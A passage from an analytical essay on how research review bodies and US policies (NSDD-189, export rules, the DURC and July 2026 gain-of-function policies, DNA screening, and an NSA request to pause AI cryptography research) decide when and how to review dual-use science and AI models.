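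The directive defines fundamental research as basic *and applied* research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development and production. A project can therefore be fundamental even if it has an obvious military use, as long as scientists would normally publish the results. The funding agency considers security separately, deciding before it awards a grant whether national security requires it to classify the results. If it doesn't classify them, nobody may restrict the research except as US statutes provide.

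The reasoning came from a 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University. The study found that technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, and that universities and open scientific communication were a minor one. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the new directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The Defense Department reaffirmed the definition in 2010, according to the National Academies' *Overview of DOD-Sponsored Fundamental Research*.

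Universities rely heavily on the directive. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, interprets it as excluding their fundamental research from export controls. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for exporting dual-use goods and technology, have a similar exemption for technology and software that researchers intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The university can usually check this in the contract. The exemption is for information, so a laboratory shipping a virus abroad still has to follow the export rules.

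This test makes sense for deciding what to keep from a foreign rival, who can read the journals anyway. It would be a poor way to decide which projects need review for misuse, because publication lets more people misuse the work. The typing team's model would probably qualify for the exemption if the team put it online for anyone to download, but might not if the team gave it only to approved hospitals, even though that restriction would make misuse less likely.

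| Test | What it measures | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Distance from AI | Not specified | The researchers, by deciding whether to apply |
| DURC, 2024 wording | Likelihood of a result, and how little a misuser would have to change | Experts' expectations; lists of agents and outcomes | The lead researcher, then the institution and the funder |
| July 2026 policy | Risk that an experiment makes an agent more dangerous | Experts' expectations; a list of outcomes | The lead researcher in writing, then the institution and the funder |
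| NSDD-189 | Openness | Whether scientists ordinarily publish such results | The funding agency, before the award |
| Export regulations | Openness | Plans to publish; terms of the contract | The researchers and their university |

### One project, from training to a living virus

Suppose a team wants to choose better flu vaccines. Flu viruses change every year, and some changes help them escape the antibodies people already have. The team plans to train a model that predicts these changes, so that manufacturers can prepare a vaccine before the new virus spreads. The same model could help someone design a virus that escapes existing vaccines.

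The team starts by training the model on genetic sequences. Under the 2024 policy, this was the first point at which anyone might have reviewed the work, though review was voluntary. The US Government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever paid for it, that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin. An institution that followed the advice would have considered whether the work should go ahead and, if so, how to share the results.

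Under the July 2026 policy, the team can train the model, publish it and use it to design new flu variants without a project review. The U.S. government states that purely computational research "is not prohibited", even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as an institution in a listed country. The same calculation may therefore be acceptable in Ohio but ineligible for federal money in a listed country. For computational work, this test depends on who does the research and where, not on how close the research is to causing harm.

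The exemption isn't quite complete. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, and institutions with federal funding have to check all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions. The flu team would therefore still have to attest that its project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. It could do so truthfully and continue, because the definitions only cover work "with a biological agent" and a computer file isn't one.

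Review begins when the team proposes to make one of its designs. If the team wants to grow a whole flu virus that escapes current vaccines, the policy applies, and reviewers must decide whether the work falls under the ban. If the team makes only the virus's surface protein to test it against antibodies, the project probably stays outside the policy, because the protein alone can't cause disease. The institution's biosafety committee also becomes involved at the physical stage. NIH's draft replacement for the biosafety guidelines wouldn't change that, because it covers only research "in laboratory settings".

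| Stage | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Voluntary review | No project review |
| Publish the model | Voluntary plan for sharing it | No project review |
| Design new variants on a computer | Voluntary review | No project review |
| Propose to make a dangerous variant | Required review | Required review, and a possible ban |

To move from the computer to the laboratory, the team has to buy DNA, which adds another check. On 5 November 2026 the White House announced a policy on screening such orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, who verify both the customer and the sequence. The duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the people who build design tools. Researchers without federal funding can still buy elsewhere, a gap that the Nuclear Threat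 Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close. Current screening software might also fail to recognise a dangerous new sequence that an AI model has generated.

The July 2026 policy also promises an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes this as an oversight body that will review how people develop and use the technology. That description seems to overstate the group's role, because the policy sets no deadline for the group's work and gives it no power over individual projects.

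### Why wait?

The best reason to start review late is that a design is not yet an organism. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop where scientists, journal editors and security specialists discussed how to share such work. Lynda Stuart, who had co-chaired an earlier National Academies study of AI in biology, told the workshop that designs are only hypotheses on a computer, and that people would have to worry about them as biological agents only once somebody physically made them.

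The later success with AI-written viral genomes partly supports Stuart, because most designs failed and the team needed a laboratory to find out which ones worked. But a high failure rate is not very reassuring if someone needs only one working design. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center similarly said at the workshop that a design tool can be useful without being completely accurate.

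A committee that reviews research early would also have to guess at its consequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said it was nearly impossible to predict how a design would perform in the laboratory or how a malicious person might apply the research. A committee that reviews the flu project at the training stage doesn't know how accurate the model will be. Reviewers can at least discuss a particular variant once the team proposes to build it.

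Basic research has many uses, and most are good. The tools that could help design a harmful protein can also help design antibodies and vaccines against it. Gronvall thought restrictions had already done damage. She said scientists knew too little about the H5N1 bird flu virus, then circulating in birds and cows, partly because research on it had been so hard to do.

Then there is the number of projects. The online archive arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, receives about 20,000 a month. Suppose ten of them are dangerous, and a quick screen catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The reviewers receive:

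9 + 0.02 × 19,990 ≈ 409 papers

Only about one in 45 of those would be dangerous. A committee that meets once a month couldn't read them all, and after a few hundred false alarms its members would probably stop reading carefully. This is a good argument against reviewing everything early, but a much weaker one against reviewing a small class of projects early, such as large models trained on viruses.

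### Why not wait?

A committee can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, although it can stop a team from making a virus. Steinn Sigurðsson, who spoke for arXiv at the workshop, said that once a paper is online, "the content is forever". People and AI systems copy it at once, and removing it later may only draw attention to it. He doubted that restrictions achieve much beyond delay, although a delay may help if vaccine makers use the time.

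Late review also misses outsiders who want to misuse the model. Suppose 10,000 people download the flu model and one in 5,000 wants to misuse it. Those two people won't submit a protocol for review. The US policy would cover the original team if it proposed a dangerous experiment, but the team isn't the main worry. DNA screening might stop the two misusers if they buy from a supplier who screens orders and the software recognises their sequence.

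The drug-toxicity case shows how a project can cause trouble without reaching a laboratory. Sean Ekins, whose company built the model, told the workshop that he'd had no training in dual use, no risk assessment and nobody to oversee him, since he owned the company. The journal meant to hold back parts of the paper, but the paper accidentally appeared online and stayed freely available for a month. People later asked Ekins for help with malicious projects, including the design of chemical weapons, and he refused. He said he probably wouldn't have published the original work if he had foreseen this. Nobody had made any of the molecules, so a rule that applies only once synthesis begins would not have covered the project.

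In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for testing models before release. They note that such models are meant to replace slow, expensive laboratory work or make it easier. If a model succeeds, the physical stage offers less protection. They recommend testing for capabilities, such as predicting changes that make a virus more transmissible, instead of checking whether a model knows about listed pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it can't include an organism that nobody has designed yet. They would begin with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, because testing for every possible biological harm would take too much work.

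The workshop participants didn't agree on a threshold. Several liked "if-then" rules, in which a particular ability triggers a particular response. If a model could design a new pathogen accurately, for example, experts would review it before publication. Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University suggested starting with the outcomes to prevent and working backwards to the point where information becomes dangerous. Gronvall said that people had mostly decided case by case because a general threshold was hard to find. Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* admitted that journals had no good general solution.

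The organisers had asked participants to concentrate on sharing research rather than doing it, which suggests that just before release is a better point to start review than training or synthesis. By then the flu team can measure what its model does, so the committee has less to guess, and nobody outside the team has a copy yet. The committee would also see far fewer projects than if it reviewed every training run. But the team will already have spent its grant and will want to publish. Agreeing on the if-then rule before training, while nobody knows the result, would help. For example, the team could promise to restrict access if the model predicts vaccine escape better than existing tools by a stated amount.

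However, restricting access may not be simple. Stuart mentioned releasing a model while withholding some of its data, but thought this would make the model less useful for good purposes and wouldn't stop a determined person, who could retrain it on other data. Restrictions could therefore begin with the data themselves.

### Grading the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI system could learn from them. More than 100 researchers had endorsed some form of data control at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary.

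| Level | What the data could teach an AI system | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or avoid detection | For people with verified identities |
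| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | For approved uses |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | For people and projects screened in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a secure computing system. They would bring their code to the data and could take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

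Some evidence suggests that training data affect what a model can do. Evo 2, one of the models behind the AI-written viral genomes, performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses because its developers had left such viruses out of its training data. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained it further on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. So leaving out data weakens a model, but anyone who has the data can undo much of the effect. This is a reason to control data before they spread, but also to doubt that controls can do much about sequences already in public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues limit their proposal to newly created data.

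The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new national board, independent of the funders, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal, and the rules would apply to companies as well as universities. The classification would depend on the family of virus, the property the experiment measures and the amount of data, which are easier to check than the evidence needed for the tests in US policy. Bloomfield and colleagues want to leave little room for local judgement, and they criticise the DURC policies for making scientists decide what is "reasonably anticipated".

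But their own levels use the same phrase. Level 3, for instance, covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain properties of human viruses. The examples they give for each level are more concrete, but some overlap. If the flu team measured how well antibodies recognise different versions of the virus, its data would fit examples at both level 3 and level 4. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary and want a board to specify virus families and quantities, which would settle many such cases.

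A deeper problem is that the levels assume biology is too complicated for a model to work out what a virus does from its genetic sequence alone. They therefore treat laboratory measurements of what a virus does as more dangerous than its sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and multiply. If future models need only the sequences, the strictest controls will be on the wrong data. The levels would need regular revision, perhaps every year.

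Even so, this is the most promising of the closeness tests for biology, because it leaves most research unrestricted and applies while control is still possible. But the secure system would be expensive, and scientists in other countries could publish the same kind of data openly. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the plan can work in the long run only if all the major countries in biology adopt similar rules.

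### Methods that serve every use

None of this helps much with general AI methods. Suppose a computer scientist finds a way to train any model at 10% lower cost. The method would make the flu model cheaper to train, along with models for translation, weather forecasting and designing toxins. Nothing in the paper would be about biology, and the author might never have worked with a biologist.

The DURC wording would exempt the method, because a misuser would still need data, computers and a harmful goal, which is far more than a minor modification. It would exempt nearly every other general method for the same reason. A looser test, such as whether the work could contribute to harm, would cover them all. Changing the wording doesn't separate general methods from one another, because most are about equally far from any particular harm. Jordan's test doesn't separate them either, since a new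 training method is plainly AI research and the committee would have to review all of them.

There are a few exceptions. A technique for removing a published chatbot's safeguards works on many models, but a misuser could apply it almost unchanged. A committee could reasonably review a paper on that technique and ignore the one about cheaper training. It would still have to consider that safety researchers may study such techniques to defend against them.

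Governments have tried other ways to sort general-purpose work. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 computing operations. Developers can count operations precisely, so the evidence was easy to supply, but the count measures the size of the training run, and a more efficient method would let a smaller run produce an equally capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on purpose and, as Pannu and colleagues report, excludes models used only for scientific research. A team can describe its own purpose honestly, but it can't control how other people use a model it has published.

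Closeness also changes with time. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or seemed likely to for many years. By the late 1970s, number theory was the basis of new methods of encryption. Hardy's judgement was reasonable at the time, and a committee in 1940 would have been right to leave him alone. The DURC definition allows for this change because it depends on what people can anticipate "based on current understanding", so a committee should expect to revisit its exemptions.

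The most workable rule is probably to exempt general methods and review the models and data produced with them. A committee would then not review the paper on cheaper training, but it would review, before release, a virus model trained with the new method. This rule would not address the harm the method does by making dangerous models cheaper for everyone, including people whose work no committee reviews, and a committee that reads one paper at a time has no good way to prevent that harm.

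## Who decides about whole fields

Other bodies can act on a whole field in ways that a review committee can't, and several already do.

| Who decides | Power over a field | Evidence | How the decision reaches a local committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Refuses to pay | Merit reviewers, its own staff, results of past grants | Conditions on each grant |
| Legislature | Bans the work, or bars public money for it | Hearings, commissioned reports, voters' complaints | Statutes, then agencies' rules |
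| Executive | Directs all its agencies at once | Agency experts, intelligence reports | Orders and policies, which agencies turn into grant conditions |
| National advisory body | Recommends, but usually can't compel | Invited experts, public comments, commissioned studies | Through whichever agency adopts its advice |
| Researchers | Decline to do the work and persuade colleagues | Their own technical knowledge | Shared norms, journals, and members who are researchers themselves |

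A funder can refuse to support a line of work without reviewing any project in it. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that NIH brought back a research network in October but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said conflicted with the network's mission. Researchers who find another sponsor can still search for these viruses.

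Funders can also make local committees enforce their rules. Institutions have to follow the current biosafety guidelines as a condition of their NIH awards. Under the draft replacement, each institution would also have to give NIH a written assurance, which would need the agency's approval and last four years. A biosafety committee may therefore apply a rule that none of its members would have chosen.

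Legislatures have more authority than funders and usually less technical knowledge. Legislators answer to voters, so they have a mandate that the review committee lacks. Since 1996 the US Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending laws that bars the use of federal health money for research that destroys human embryos. Privately funded scientists carried on. A later clause stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, which in effect closes that work to everyone in the country. An IRB that receives such a proposal therefore doesn't need an opinion on whether people should edit their descendants' genes.

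National advisory bodies have time to study a question but depend on others to act on their advice. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, and NIH commissioned a study of the risks and benefits that ran to more than 1,000 pages. In May 2016 the board concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits don't justify their risks, but that reviewers would have to assess individual experiments to identify them. The government adopted a new review process in December 2017, more than three years after the pause began.

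Researchers can move faster. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Nobody had made one, and most of the group thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to support the attempt. The warning was more credible because some of them were giving up their own work towards mirror cells, but the group had no power over scientists who disagreed.

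### A class of research that should never be done

The U.S. government turned that warning into a funding rule in July 2026, in its policy on high-risk life sciences research. The policy's premise is that the benefits of some research clearly don't outweigh the risks, and that such work "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The government makes this judgement about a whole class of projects before anyone has read a proposal.

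The government can withhold federal money, but it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping the research everywhere in the United States would take new legislation. A university with federal life sciences funding must still report annually any privately funded work in the banned or borderline categories. The government "strongly" encourages institutions without such funding to set up similar oversight but does not require it, although failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal money.

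The U.S. government's ban on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research applies to experiments on biological agents if the consequences for society could be serious and the experiment aims at one of seven outcomes, produces one, or runs a substantial risk of producing one:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine's effectiveness against it
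3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. producing an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic

Much ordinary microbiology involves one of these outcomes. A student who grows harmless bacteria in low doses of an antibiotic to see how resistance develops is seeking the third. The requirement of serious consequences keeps the student's experiment legal, so the legality of such work depends on how reviewers interpret that requirement.

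A footnote to the first outcome is an odd place for the reference to mirror organisms, because that outcome is about making an existing agent more harmful, and a mirror bacterium would be a new organism whose effects nobody has measured. Still, the government's intention is clear enough. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, no government had formally legislated against this research before, and some scientists consider a ban premature.

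### From the university to the independent body

Under the policy, an institution whose research might fall into the banned class must set up an institutional review entity (IRE). The IRE needs at least five members who know enough life science to review such work and have no conflict of interest. The U.S. government encourages but does not require institutions to add people from the local community and the biosafety committee. So an IRE could consist entirely of professors from the same university, whereas a biosafety committee must have two outsiders.

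If a lead researcher thinks a proposal might be DGOF research, the IRE helps the researcher write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, the researcher and the IRE write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The IRE then checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. The IRE therefore helps write the plan it later enforces, which is unusual for a review committee. The policy doesn't explicitly give it the power to refuse a project.

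The proposal then goes to a single independent review body that serves every federal funding agency. Its members are officials and specialists in subjects from molecular biology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement. It should send the funder a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 if the research is for a declared emergency or critical to national security. It publishes a report on its recommendations every year.

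The body can audit at most a quarter of researchers' negative answers each year, so if it picks at random, a mistaken answer has at least a three in four chance of going unaudited that year. Funding agencies are also supposed to look for mistakes, but they see only the proposals they are considering.

According to Huxiu, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework. This is mostly fair, since each department ran its own panel under the 2024 policy. The new body is independent of the office behind a particular grant, but the funding agencies set it up and its members may be government officials, so it is less clearly independent of the government's wider aims.

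### Sorting projects, and weighing them anyway

The independent body has a long list of specialists, but it decides only whether a project falls in the banned class, DGOF research. It receives a project because someone thinks the work could lead to one of the seven outcomes, and the project can get federal money only after a review to ensure that it does *not* meet the definition of DGOF research. The body does not judge whether research in that class might be worth doing, because the government has already decided that. Even the plan for reducing risk has to explain how the team will avoid doing DGOF research, rather than how to do it safely.

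But the members can't sort projects without weighing them. Suppose a team wants to learn how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a new drug by exposing it to low doses and studying the survivors. The team is seeking a resistant strain, which is the third outcome, so the ban applies if the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. government's definition of this phrase covers any event with substantial bad effects on at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment.

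One member points out that older drugs would still cure anyone infected with the new strain, and concludes that the ban doesn't cover the project. Another imagines the strain spreading through a city where few patients finish their treatment, and concludes that the ban does cover it. Both have read the definition correctly, but they disagree about how likely an escape is and how much harm would follow, as two members of an ordinary committee might.

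In a footnote to the definition, the government also notes that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible negative consequences. If the resistance study would help chemists design a better drug, a member could cite that benefit as a reason to keep the study out of the banned class.

The premise is therefore partly circular. The government bans DGOF research because its benefits don't outweigh its risks, but for some projects the body must compare benefits and risks to decide whether they count as DGOF research. For those projects, the ban amounts to a rule against research that isn't worth the risk, and the 2024 policy already had such a rule.

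The new policy still changes some outcomes. The footnote mentions only medical countermeasures, so a study that would improve basic understanding of a pathogen has no explicit benefit for reviewers to weigh against its risks. A project plainly in the banned class also can't be approved, whatever its safeguards, whereas a panel under the 2024 policy could have approved it if the work were done in a better laboratory.

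### Forty projects on hold

Researchers felt the effects long before the policy existed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. In June NIH issued *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), a notice about carrying out the order. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that researchers had until the end of the month to say whether their grants complied.

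The agency then disagreed internally about which projects to pause. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's account. Staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that could potentially meet the definition, then cut the list to those they decided did meet it. NIH called this assessment inappropriate, and its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. If the order was to pause everything that *might* qualify, Memoli's objection was reasonable. But the staff had done the sorting that the independent body is now supposed to do. Without that sorting, a project could stay paused just because nobody had yet decided that it was safe.

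The result was 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually consider the bacterium likely to cause a dangerous new outbreak. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and didn't work directly with pathogens. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

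Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, objected that every suspended award had passed peer review and complied with the existing rules on biohazards. Its director, Mark Harrington, called the new approach "a poison arrow directed at infectious disease more broadly". In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations, warning that the suspensions would hold back treatments and diagnostics (ASM, 2025). These groups have an interest in the funding, but tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so even a modest delay to useful research could do serious harm. The government hasn't published an assessment that compares this harm with the danger of each project.

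### Support for the aim, doubts about the wording

Supporters of the policy emphasise that it finally sets a clear limit. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and praised its independent assessments and strong enforcement. Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the decision aimed to reduce risk while maintaining support for science.

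Marc Lipsitch's reaction is more informative because he shares the government's aim. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, cautiously supported the 2025 order, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time. When the full policy came out, he told *Science* that the ways the government could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). If a longtime advocate of stricter controls can't tell what the policy will forbid, a university committee probably can't either.

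ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but finds the boundary ambiguous between DGOF research, which gets no federal money, and "potential" DGOF research, which gets a review. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist, thinks the policy is intended to discourage all research on infectious diseases. In Huxiu's account, she also points out that scientists run experiments because they can't always predict the results.

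Others think the government chose the wrong remedy. Allen Segal, the microbiologists' chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today what specific gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Her question about membership is a good one because the body's decisions depend so much on judgement. A single body should at least fill the gap in consistency, since separate departmental panels could have reached different answers about similar projects.

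The penalties make vague wording more expensive. A researcher who fails to recognise that a project has become DGOF research can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences money for up to five years. Suppose a laboratory depends on $2 million a year in federal grants, and its director sees a 3% chance that reviewers will later decide an experiment broke the rule. The expected loss could be as high as:

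0.03 × 5 × $2 million = $300,000

An experiment worth less than that to the laboratory isn't worth the risk, even though it is 97% likely to be allowed. The director would probably drop it without telling anyone, so it wouldn't appear in the count of suspended projects. Some of the experiments lost this way will be dangerous, and the government may think that stopping them justifies losing some useful ones, but it has no way to know how many useful ones are lost.

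### Where the policy stood in late 2026

The White House science office approved the policy on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent body and 120 days to publish guidance, although the policy's opening pages give them 180 days for the guidance. The 90-day and 120-day deadlines had both passed by the end of November, counting from either date. Institutions have 180 days to set up their IREs, which takes them into January 2027.

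It wasn't clear by early December whether the agencies had met their deadlines. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the flagged projects on hold until the guidance and the review body exist. Universities have to wait too. The University of South Alabama's web page for its scientists, *Dangerous Gain of Function (DGoF) Research*, was still under construction while the biosafety office waited for federal instructions.

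The projects won't restart when the suspension ends either, because flagged ones still have to go through the new review. If the body had opened in mid-November and taken its full 90 days to review the first batch, those teams would have had an answer in mid-February 2027, about 20 months after NIH's notice. Few research groups can keep their staff for that long without funding.

### A request to pause cryptography research

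An executive agency can also try to slow a field by asking companies to pause their work. In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The request would limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates.

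On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The agency and the companies were answering different questions. A pause would apply to the whole line of research, including work that might strengthen encryption. The companies' restrictions apply to particular findings and uses of their models, so they are closer to what a review committee does with a single project. The safeguards on model use are necessary because, even if a company withholds a paper about an attack, a customer may be able to find the attack again if the model that found it is on sale.

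*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing down. She supports careful disclosure of dangerous results, but she thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause in one place may therefore only let others get ahead.

Whether she is right depends on how long it takes to fix a weakness and how long it takes an adversary to find it. Suppose two laboratories have found signs of a weakness in a common cipher. They need three more months to understand it well enough to design a replacement, and installing the replacement everywhere takes another 24 months. A hostile government will find the weakness on its own in 30 months. If the research continues, the new cipher is in place after 27 months, three months before the government finds the weakness.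 If the laboratories pause for a year first, it is in place after 39 months, and the government can read people's messages for nine months.

If the hostile government needed ten years instead, the pause would do no such damage, and it would leave less time for someone to steal the results before replacement encryption was ready. Still, Goldwasser's assumption seems safer, because AI is making this kind of discovery easier for everyone and replacing encryption is slow. In 2022 the US government gave itself until 2035 to move its systems to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

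The NSA may know things that would change this estimate, such as how close a rival is. That is the best reason to take its request seriously, but the request is hard to assess because outsiders can't examine the evidence. The agency also has mixed interests, since it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and can benefit when a weakness stays secret.

### The voluntary review of the 1980s

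The same agency had a similar dispute with universities almost 50 years earlier. In the mid-1970s academics began publishing strong new methods of encryption, a subject that governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such work might break arms export rules. The next year the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, but withdrew it after protests.

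The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a way to see papers before they were published. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group of academics and an NSA representative. The group considered compulsory review but in 1981 recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a paper. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member advisory committee. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from the National Academy of Sciences' nominees. The author could still publish against the committee's advice. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would harm research.

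The arrangement had an obvious weakness, which was that a paper could get out even after its author's employer agreed not to publish it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Even so, the 1981 system had advantages over the 2026 request. The NSA had to object to a particular paper, so cryptographers could carry on with everything else. Authors could also appeal to a committee whose members mostly came from outside the agency. The published accounts of the request don't mention such a committee. Setting one up would be fairly easy, since a few cryptographers with security clearances could hear both sides without revealing the findings.

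The rest of the system would be harder to copy because it reviewed work at publication. That made sense when an academic might write a few papers a year. AI models can produce results much faster, and a company may use a result in its products or keep it secret without writing a paper. Reviewers would need to see findings when the model produces them and test whether the public version of the model can reproduce them.

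### Sending a worry upward

Local committees mostly receive these field-level decisions, but they can also offer useful feedback because they see proposals before anyone else does. Under the July 2026 policy, each agency's annual report to the White House must include any recommendations for changing the oversight process. An IRE that keeps seeing harmless antibody studies flagged could ask its funder to raise the problem in that report, though the funder isn't obliged to do so.

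Biosafety committees used to have a more direct route, through the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), the NIH body on which Jordan modelled her federal tier. Besides reviewing single projects, the RAC set a limit for the whole field of gene therapy by declining to consider proposals for genetic changes that patients would pass on to their children. A local committee with such a proposal could cite the national position instead of having to reach its own.

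From 2016, a biosafety committee or IRB could ask for a public RAC review if it thought a gene therapy trial would benefit significantly from one. The trial also had to meet at least one of three criteria, such as using a delivery method that nobody had tried in people and whose risks were unknown. The criteria were about safety, so a committee that considered the trial safe but worried about where the field was heading had no grounds for a referral.

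The RAC's 2019 successor, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), considered whole technologies instead. One was gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit them. NExTRAC reported on gene drives in 2021. In 2024 NIH amended its biosafety guidelines to set minimum containment for the modified organisms and require local committees to review the work. Local committees could then judge single projects under rules that grew out of a review of the whole field.

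However, NExTRAC, which dealt with whole fields, took its questions from NIH's director. A biosafety committee that noticed a troubling pattern in its proposals could write a letter but had no right to put the matter on the agenda. NExTRAC's predecessor, the RAC, had been open to referrals, but only of single trials. Jordan's federal committee for AI would also be limited to individual projects, because she designed it to advise on risky ones.

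An AI committee could combine the two. Suppose the member who objects to detecting illness from behaviour still objects after the typing team has agreed to every safeguard. The committee should judge the project on its harm as usual, and separately write a one-page referral that describes the practice, lists the projects that raised the concern and explains why safeguards on one project can't resolve it. It could send the referral to the funder now, or to a national body if one existed. The project shouldn't have to wait for the answer, because otherwise any member could block a study indefinitely by referring it. If the team plans to release something it can't take back, the committee could let the research begin but delay the release until a fixed date.

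The national body would need a duty to reply to referrals, since otherwise it could ignore them. For example, if five committees referred the same practice within a year, the body might have six months to publish an answer. It could also ask every university for details of its projects involving that practice, which no local committee can do.

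## How existing committees set their scope

Jordan designed a new committee, but several older ones already review AI research and have had to decide which questions about it to answer. The most common is the research ethics committee, which Americans call an IRB. Two British publications, released a year apart, give nearly opposite advice on whether these committees should consider misuse and other harm to society.

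### Should ethics committees look past the volunteers?

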